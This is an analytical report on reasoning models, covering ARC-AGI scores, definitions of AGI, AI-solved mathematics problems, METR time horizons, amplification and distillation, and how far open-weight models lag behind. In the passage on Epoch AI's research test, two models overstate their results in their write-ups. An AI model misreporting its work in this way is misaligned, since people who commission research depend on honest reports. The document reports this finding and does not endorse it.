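These objections explain only some of the results. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 10 disks takes around 10,000 of the 64,000 tokens available, but the models were already failing at about 10 disks. They also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and let the model solve the tower in stages so that length mattered less. It still struggled at around eight disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable cases, and the model solved cases with more than 100 pairs.

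Small errors account for much of the trouble with long solutions. To have even a 50% chance of getting 1,023 moves right in a row, a model can make a mistake on no more than about 0.07% of them:

(1 − 0.00068)¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.50.

Later work dealt with this by changing the system around the model. Meyerson and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), gave a small model without reasoning training the method for the Tower of Hanoi and asked for one move per call. The system collected votes on each move until one answer was far enough ahead. It solved a 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Tools made a similar difference in Yiu's tests of tracking a changing state.

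The Tower of Hanoi is also a poor test of unfamiliar problems, because it is a standard exercise in programming courses and its solution is widely available online. The Apple study is better evidence that writing out a long trace is an unreliable way to carry out a known procedure. The early failures on River Crossing are harder to dismiss, because a solution of 11 moves gives small errors few chances to add up.

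### Practice, cost and short-lived tests

The most serious objection to the ARC-AGI scores is that developers may have trained their models on similar puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. The 2025 competition winner scored 24% after training on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third test, warns that even carefully made sets of fixed puzzles can lose their value as training data expands to target them. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still generate large numbers of similar puzzles to train it on.

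The amount of practice in a model's training matters a great deal under Chollet's definition of intelligence, because practice counts against a system. ARC Prize reports the cost of running a model on the test, and ARC-AGI-3 also counts actions, but neither measures how much practice went into the training. A score of 95% therefore can't show by itself how intelligent a model is in Chollet's sense.

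Some results suggest that specialised practice can raise scores a lot. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2026 competition. o3, a far larger model with broad knowledge of the world, had scored 3% the year before. Doing well on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't guarantee doing well on the games in ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's results, the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on the puzzles but 5.8% on the games. The harness may account for some of that difference, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

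Practice is a less convincing explanation for the best results on ARC-AGI-3, because each game has its own rules and goal. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. A developer could have trained it to explore new games in general, but that is a much broader skill than solving one type of puzzle.

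The objection about cost was strong in 2024, when o3's best score cost roughly 900 times as much per puzzle as paying a person. A year later, GPT-5.2 scored about 90% on ARC-AGI-1 for around $12 per puzzle, mostly because it needed fewer parallel attempts. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes a system based on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b that scored over 40% for less than a cent. On ARC-AGI-3, a run with Astra still costs thousands of dollars, so cost remains a fair objection there.

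AI systems took five years to pass 85% on ARC-AGI-1, about 15 months at most on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. This could mean that models are getting better at unfamiliar problems in general, or that developers are getting faster at preparing for whichever test is current. Scores on a new test, before anyone can prepare for it, are the most informative, and so far they have been very low: 3% for o3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.51% at the launch of ARC-AGI-3. But the official harness held down scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the 0.51% probably understates what models could already do.

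ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. If existing models did well on it in the first week, with the settings ordinary customers use, it would be hard to attribute their scores to practice on the test.

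## Are reasoning models a step toward general intelligence?

The answer depends on which definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) we use. Reasoning models have brought AI closer to doing most paid work, which is roughly OpenAI's definition. The case is weaker if AGI means matching the full range of human thought, because most of the measured progress is on tasks with checkable answers, and models still do badly at some kinds of work that depend on judgement.

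### What people mean by AGI

OpenAI's charter, quoted in EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without thinking at all like a person. A very capable system could still fall short if it needed constant supervision.

The closest thing to a direct test is GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, but OpenAI published no GDPval score when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It did report that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate ordinary computer programs, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task. This is real progress, but only on one of the skills that many office jobs need.

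Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, adds that Hassabis expects consistency, so a system that excels in one setting but fails in another would not qualify. Hassabis has suggested training a system only on what people knew in about 1910 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Nearly everyone alive would fail that test, so Hassabis is comparing AI with the best human minds.

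Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, has a lower threshold called "Minimal AGI", which a system reaches when it can do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. It doesn't require achievements like Einstein's. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026), Legg provisionally estimates a 65% chance of reaching it before 2028.

The same model can look very different under these definitions. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted, the reverse of most people. This weakness counts heavily against Astra under Legg's definition, since people can typically understand a request. Under OpenAI's definition, it matters only as far as it stops Astra from doing paid work, and careful instructions might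 get around it. It hardly matters under Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns new skills.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute what "intelligence" and "generality" mean, so more data won't settle whether reasoning models are a step toward general intelligence.

### Has an "AGI era" begun?

At the Astra launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the audience to "the AGI era". According to Bauschard, Brockman said it was not unreasonable to think the era had started, and that people might one day look back on Astra as its beginning. He also described AGI as more a mission or spiritual concept than a contractual threshold.

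The best argument for Brockman's view is the range of tasks a single model can now do. Earlier AI systems could beat any human at one game and do nothing else. Astra can write software, operate a computer and work out the rules of a game it has never seen, usually in fewer moves than the median person who tried it. Brockman's remark was also a historical claim, and an era can begin before its main invention is finished, but no measurement possible in 2026 could show such a claim to be wrong.

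The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied the same day in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), which he labelled very tentative. He called Astra impressive and felt vindicated that it had written symbolic world models, meaning explicit descriptions of objects and the rules they follow, while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs them. But he said that nobody knew how robust this ability was, and that success on the games did not prove AGI. He expected Astra to be best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended work.

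Marcus has reason to worry about robustness, because a high average score can hide serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to look for flaws in KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, using tactics that a decent human player could have defeated. Nobody had found this weakness by watching KataGo beat strong players.

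Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that Marcus sees language models as groundwork for a later kind of system. On that view, they are a step of sorts toward AGI, but more training and inference compute alone will not produce it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) raise a more specific objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, the scores that have risen fastest are a poor guide to general ability, because those scores measure verifiable tasks, which developers can train on directly.

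They also distinguish what AI can do from its effects. For example, a model might find promising drugs much faster than people can, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials to finish. So a system could meet OpenAI's definition of general intelligence in tests well before the economy changed much.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence that reasoning ability extends beyond exam questions. DeepSeek trained R1 on problems with known answers and left out proofs because they were too hard to check. Two years ago it was reasonable to doubt that this kind of training would help much with research mathematics, where the goal is to prove statements that nobody has proved.

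It has evidently helped, along with everything else developers changed in those two years. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November with the company's internal Claude models.

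Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This doesn't support the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples because a computer can search for them by brute force.

On 6 October, OpenAI published results on 372 major open problems, 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given a model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 (about 234) as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. It had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 by the time Leech and colleagues wrote. For 42% of the 372, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

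The average result took about three hours of the computation behind ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent about 11 times that amount for each problem on which it published something. This is still small compared with a mathematician's annual salary.

The results also show the model using known ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite technique that replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. OpenAI's model used it in solving two problems that Sauer thought could hardly be further apart. A person who did this would get credit for insight. It also resembles Chollet's account of o3 solving puzzles by combining things it already knew,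 and it falls short of Hassabis's test, which requires a new theory of the physical world.

These results weaken the claim that reasoning models can only repeat what they have practised. They are less informative about open-ended work, because a proof is either right or wrong and a computer can often check it. People had also decided which problems were worth solving, and stated them precisely, before the model began.

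### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It times skilled people on many tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same ones. In METR's 2025 study, Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how quickly success falls off, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

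The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase a year, much faster than Kwa and colleagues found in 2025.

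A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean it can be left alone for that long. In the 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were roughly a fifth as long. If that ratio still holds, the best public models can complete tasks of around five hours 80% of the time.

METR also tried tasks that a program can't score, and found that models were improving on those too. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

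How long a task takes is different from how open-ended it is. A programmer with a full set of tests can work for days with a clear signal of progress, while someone deciding which test would be worth building has no such signal, even if the decision takes an afternoon.

### Deciding what is worth trying

AI research is a convenient place to look for this difference, because researchers can judge the results and developers are eager for models to do it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2.

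Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This matters more in research than in an exam, because whoever commissioned the work usually has no answer key and depends on the report. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. These models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent. Any test of this kind has the same problem, because later models are likely to have been exposed to a discovery once it is public.

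Kirgis and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that researchers had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering themselves. Those researchers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. Kapoor and colleagues use this result to argue that agents cannot yet do open-ended research, and plan to repeat such tests as models improve.

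A third experiment tests judgement alone. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked them to choose the better proposal. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while people would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about plus or minus ten points, so the score is barely distinguishable from guessing but clearly below the human estimate.

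More capable models did no better. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near 50% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%. In the same month, Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the provider adapter. These two results are hard to reconcile if a single general ability produced both.

None of these experiments is large. Epoch AI's covers one discovery, Kirgis and colleagues' covers two questions, and *TASTE* covers one field in which experts often disagree. All three show a gap between solving a well-defined problem and choosing a good one, which supports Marcus as well as Kapoor and colleagues. Whether the gap is growing is less certain. The *TASTE* scores suggest that it is, while METR found improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Settling the question would require running the same open-ended tests on several generations of models, and few such tests are more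 than a few months old.

### Faster research without better judgement

AI appears to be speeding up research at the leading companies, even though models are so poor at open-ended research. In the autumn of 2026, METR examined Anthropic from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. "RSI" in the title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

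Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret what they had seen.

Even at face value, the estimate is compatible with weak judgement. Suppose AI removes a share s of the time that a research project takes, and people do the rest at the same speed as before. The project then goes faster by a factor of

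1 / (1 − s).

To double the pace, AI has to cut the time a project takes by half. If AI caused just over half of the increase that METR estimated, it raised the pace by about 50%, which requires cutting the time by only a third. Writing code, running experiments and fixing errors could easily take up a third of a project, so AI could have sped up the work this much while Anthropic's researchers still made every important choice about what to try.

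The same formula shows why judgement may matter more later. If people's choices take up a fifth of the original time and AI can't help with them, research can never go more than five times as fast, however good the models become at everything else. Mowshowitz is more worried. On his reading, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The tests of judgement suggest that judgement could be a bottleneck, but AI doesn't need excellent judgement if it can run enough experiments to make up for poor choices.

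### How search trained a better Go player

Inference compute can also produce better models more directly. A developer can spend a lot of computation to get better answers out of a model, then train a new model to give those answers without the extra computation. Researchers call the first step amplification and the second distillation. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model.

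Forethought uses AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, as its main example. Its neural network took a board position as input and produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. The network began with random parameters, so its first moves were nonsense. DeepMind gave the program the rules of Go but no human games to learn from.

The program then improved in a cycle, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) set out in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*.

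1. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. In each simulation, it repeatedly chose the move with the highest value of

   Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

   where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of simulations that have reached the position, n is the number that have tried the move, and c is a constant. The second part favours moves that look promising but have had few trials, and it shrinks as n grows.
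2. The share of simulations that went through each move became a new set of probabilities. These were usually better than the network's own, because they took into account what might happen several moves later.
3. The program played 25,000 games against itself in this way. Training then adjusted the network to make its move probabilities more like those from the search, and its estimates of the winner more like the actual results.
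4. If the new network won at least 55% of 400 games against the old one, it took over and generated the next 25,000 games.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, in 2016. A larger network trained for 40 days and became stronger still.

Its ratings show how much each part of the cycle added. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the final program scored 5,185 with search. The network on its own, playing whichever move it thought most likely, scored 3,055. By the usual formula, a gap of 2,130 points gives odds of

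10^(2130/400) ≈ 211,000

to one, so search was still adding an enormous amount. But 3,055 is also close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015, and that version did use search. Distillation had put nearly as much skill into a single look at the board as the earlier program got from thinking many moves ahead.

### Can language models do the same?

Models already produce some of the data used to train reasoning models. RLVR makes a model's own successful attempts more likely, and DeepSeek also trained R1 on model-written reasoning traces, most of which had reached correct answers. Forethought describes how a developer could go further by having a reasoning model write large numbers of proofs and programs, then adding the best to the pre-training data for the next base model. It also mentions suggestions that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to train o3.

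The gains could build up quickly if each round worked well. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model run with 1,000 times the usual inference compute should perform as well as one with 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 more orders of magnitude of pre-training compute. If the next model keeps half of that improvement, each round is equivalent to slightly more than a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, and three rounds are equivalent to more than a thousandfold increase. This is why Forethought thinks the process might lead to explosive growth in capabilities.

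But that calculation assumes that amplification works equally well every time, which was unusually easy to achieve in Go. The program could use the rules to work out exactly what each move would do, and every game ended with a definite winner. AlphaGo Zero's evaluation of a position could be wrong for a while, but the results of its games would eventually correct it.

Language models get a definite result, like the outcome of a game, only on some tasks, such as writing a Lean proof or a program with good tests. For an essay or a research plan, Forethought suggests generating many drafts, editing them over several rounds and keeping those that score best for originality and insight, but a model or person has to do the scoring. If the scorer were a model that is near chance at judging research proposals, the next model would learn the scorer's mistakes as readily as its good choices, and each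 further round could reinforce those mistakes.

Finding suitable problems is another difficulty. AlphaGo Zero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, but a language model doesn't get harder mathematics problems by getting better at the old ones. A model learns nothing from RLVR on problems it always or never solves, so developers have to keep finding new ones that it solves only some of the time. Open problems in mathematics may now help, since models solve a fair number of them and Lean can check the proofs.

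Repeated rounds might also leave less for search to find. Yue and colleagues' trained models gave less varied answers than their base models and solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. A successor trained on such answers would start with fewer approaches to try. AlphaGo Zero avoided this partly by adding random noise to its move probabilities during self-play, so that it kept exploring moves it rated poorly. It isn't clear how well similar methods work with language models over many rounds.

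So repeated amplification and distillation will probably improve models most in mathematics and programming, where they are already strongest. That would widen the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe, unless skill in those fields also improves judgement elsewhere. The *TASTE* results give some reason to doubt that it does, but they don't rule it out.

### Learning that lasts after the task

A reasoning model can learn a great deal during a task and keep none of it afterwards. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra works out the rules, writes them down in its own shorthand and uses them on later levels. What it learns is held in the text it is processing, and its parameters do not change during the game. If it played the same game the next day without its notes, it would have to work out everything again.

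Training makes lasting changes to a model, but it is slow. R1-Zero, for example, needed millions of attempts. People can learn quickly and still remember what they learned. Someone in a new job picks things up from single examples and still knows them a year later.

This sort of familiarity matters a lot in ordinary work. In their 2025 study of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues found that programmers they had hired took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who regularly maintained it took to fix the same problems. A model that is new to every task is in the hired programmers' position, although it reads much faster. Time horizons mostly compare models with skilled people who are also new to the task, so they leave out much of what makes an experienced employee valuable. Lacking this familiarity is a significant gap under OpenAI's definition and a missing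 part of human cognition under Hassabis's.

The simplest remedy is to save notes. Frieder's competition agents kept files of confirmed rules and useful scripts, and many coding agents do something similar. Notes work well for facts that are easy to write down, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as a sense of which approach is likely to fail. The model also has to read the notes again each time, which takes more computation as they grow, and someone has to make sure it reads the right ones.

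A developer could instead train the model on records of its own work. This is distillation with the model as its own teacher. Frieder also did this, using reinforcement learning on recordings of the agents' games. But new training can damage old skills, as it did in some of the models that Wang, Li and colleagues trained. A company serving many customers would also have to decide whether to train one model on records from all of them, which could expose one customer's information to another, or maintain a separate version for each.

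Lasting learning may not be necessary. A model that could read a company's entire records at the start of every task might do as well as an experienced employee, even if it remembered nothing between tasks. A fair test would give the same model a job for several months and let it keep any notes it writes. The test would compare the model's work on the hundredth day with its work on the first, and do the same for a person who started on the same day.

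## How does reasoning ability spread from one model to another?

No developer has kept the abilities of reasoning models to itself for long. Models that anyone can download match the best closed ones after roughly four to ten months, depending on the tasks and on how researchers measure the gap. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher). Distillation costs little and works well, but people disagree about how much of the catching up it explains.

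### How distillation works

Distilling a reasoning model takes four steps:

1. Collect prompts, preferably hard ones from many fields.
2. Send each prompt to the teacher and record its reasoning trace and answer.
3. Remove bad examples, such as garbled text or solutions that a check shows to be wrong.
4. Train the student to predict the recorded text one token at a time, as in pre-training.

The last step adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

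loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens in the trace and answer, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and p is the probability the student gave that token. If the student gives every token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At 0.9 it is 0.11.

The original method used more information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Training on the teacher's text shows the student only the token that the software happened to pick, while the 2015 method shows it all three numbers. It usually softens them first by dividing the teacher's raw scores, s, by a "temperature" τ:

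qₖ = e^(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ).

With τ = 2, the three probabilities become about 70%, 22% and 7%. The loss at each position is then −Σ qₖ ln pₖ, summed over every possible token. The student can now learn from a single example that the second token was a reasonable choice and the third a poor one.

People who buy access to a closed model generally can't do this and have to learn from its text alone. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, points out that the interfaces companies sell do not expose the necessary information. A developer can do it when distilling its own model or one with public weights.

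Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. In *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses that term for distillation by people who access the teacher model covertly or break its owner's terms. One of its concerns is that the student model may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safety measures.

### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

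A student model that trains on AIME problems with only their final answers gets just a few tokens to learn from per problem, and it has to learn to produce the answer without the intermediate steps that many problems need. A 10,000-token reasoning trace breaks the same problem into small steps, most of which the student can nearly do already, and the student can learn something from each step.

A teacher's trace can also show a student model how to solve a problem that the student never solves by itself. The student would learn nothing from such a problem in RLVR, because none of its attempts would succeed. The Frontier Model Forum describes reasoning traces as a prime target for people who copy a model without permission.

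A model can learn from another model's reasoning traces even when many of them are wrong. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 traces from a Google model, only 53.6% of which their automatic grader judged correct. The student model still improved greatly at mathematics. It presumably learned ways of working, such as checking a result or trying a second approach, more than particular facts.

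### The first distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek released six distilled models along with R1 in January 2025. It took existing open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family and trained them on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. It used no reinforcement learning on them, though it expected that adding some would help. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores for a single attempt:

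| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Distilled Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
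| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| R1, 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The smallest model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but much lower on science questions and programming. Small student models seem to copy a way of reasoning more easily than the knowledge that many tasks also require.

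The reinforcement-learning row matters most for the spread of reasoning ability. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model directly with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, and it scored 25.6 points lower on the AIME than the distilled model of the same size. Training the small model to imitate a strong teacher model worked better and took less computation. DeepSeek adds that going beyond the best existing abilities may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, since imitation requires a teacher model that already has those abilities.

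Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how few training examples would be enough. They started with 59,029 questions and removed those with technical errors or bad formatting, then those that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. They chose 1,000 of these across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning traces. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek used for its own costs, the training cost about $14, not counting the cost of generating the traces.

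The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and the trained model solved 15. The trained model solved 17 when software made it reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait". The Google teacher model solved 18. On graduate-level science questions the gain was smaller, from 49.0% to 59.6%, well below the 73.3% of OpenAI's o1-preview.

Choosing the 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, lowered the AIME score by about 30 points on average, while training on all 59,000 brought little further gain. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes this small set's success as evidence that the reasoning ability was already latent in the model. That is plausible for 1,000 examples, but a student trained on 800,000 can probably also gain new abilities, since Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from R1 beat its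 base model no matter how many attempts both had.

Small models have since improved a lot. Epoch AI scores Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, at 144.9 on its capability index, compared with 142.2 for the May 2025 version of R1. The margins of error overlap, so the two are about level. Qwen 3.5 Flash is the hosted version of an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, about a nineteenth as many as R1. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 18 gigabytes and fit on a high-end gaming card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware generally match frontier models within a year of their release.

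### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It tested this by recalculating its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

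That rule is generous, because an open model that is probably still behind can count as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, which suggests a lag of about seven months. The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that companies don't always release their best closed models.

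*How far behind are open models* sets score thresholds, usually five points apart, on each of 17 benchmarks and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and R1 crossed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

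The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that open developers train more directly for well-known benchmarks. But part of the difference might come from how the models are run. To keep private questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faulty installations can lower the scores.

Hacking ability matters more for access control than an average over benchmarks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the American government's AI testing body, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American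 models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind the frontier.

AISI treats this lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But the length of the lag isn't reliable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not necessarily test hacking, so the release doesn't show that Amodei was wrong, but a forecast based on the average lag can evidently miss a sudden jump.

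### Will the leaders' advantage shrink?

One argument says that the gap should eventually close without any copying. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, start from a standard formula for how well a language model predicts text:

loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is training compute in FLOP. The formula has strongly diminishing returns. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining avoidable loss, so the same proportional increase buys less and less.

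They then compare a leading company, which multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000. Better chips and algorithms multiply what a dollar buys by about 3.9 each year for both. If both start at $1,000, their difference in loss under the formula peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to about 0.09 after ten years, even though the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much.

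People who only run models should catch up even faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model about nine times as large each year, so it will eventually be enough to run the largest one. They think the same diminishing returns apply if developers scale up inference compute instead of training compute.

In their own data, the best models in a fixed price range were catching up with the best models overall, but when they grouped models by number of parameters, the gap looked constant or growing. They also doubt that the argument covers reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let a model learn things beyond predicting human text.

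A small difference in prediction can also become a large one on a long task, because errors add up. If one mistake ruins a 200-step task, a model that gets 99.5% of its steps right succeeds 37% of the time, compared with 13% for a model that gets 99% right. Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect in their model, where the leader's advantage lasts longer on tasks with more steps.

In 2026, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models often kept improving at token budgets where older ones had stopped, so a large budget can widen the gap between a leading model and a weaker one. AISI saw a similar pattern between closed and open models. The open model GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens. In the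 simulated attack, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the long attack it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it came out. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

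The overall gap between Chinese and American models hasn't shrunk steadily either. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American policy group SCSP, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one on Epoch AI's index in September 2023 and about 3 points behind in January 2025. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about 9 points. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158.

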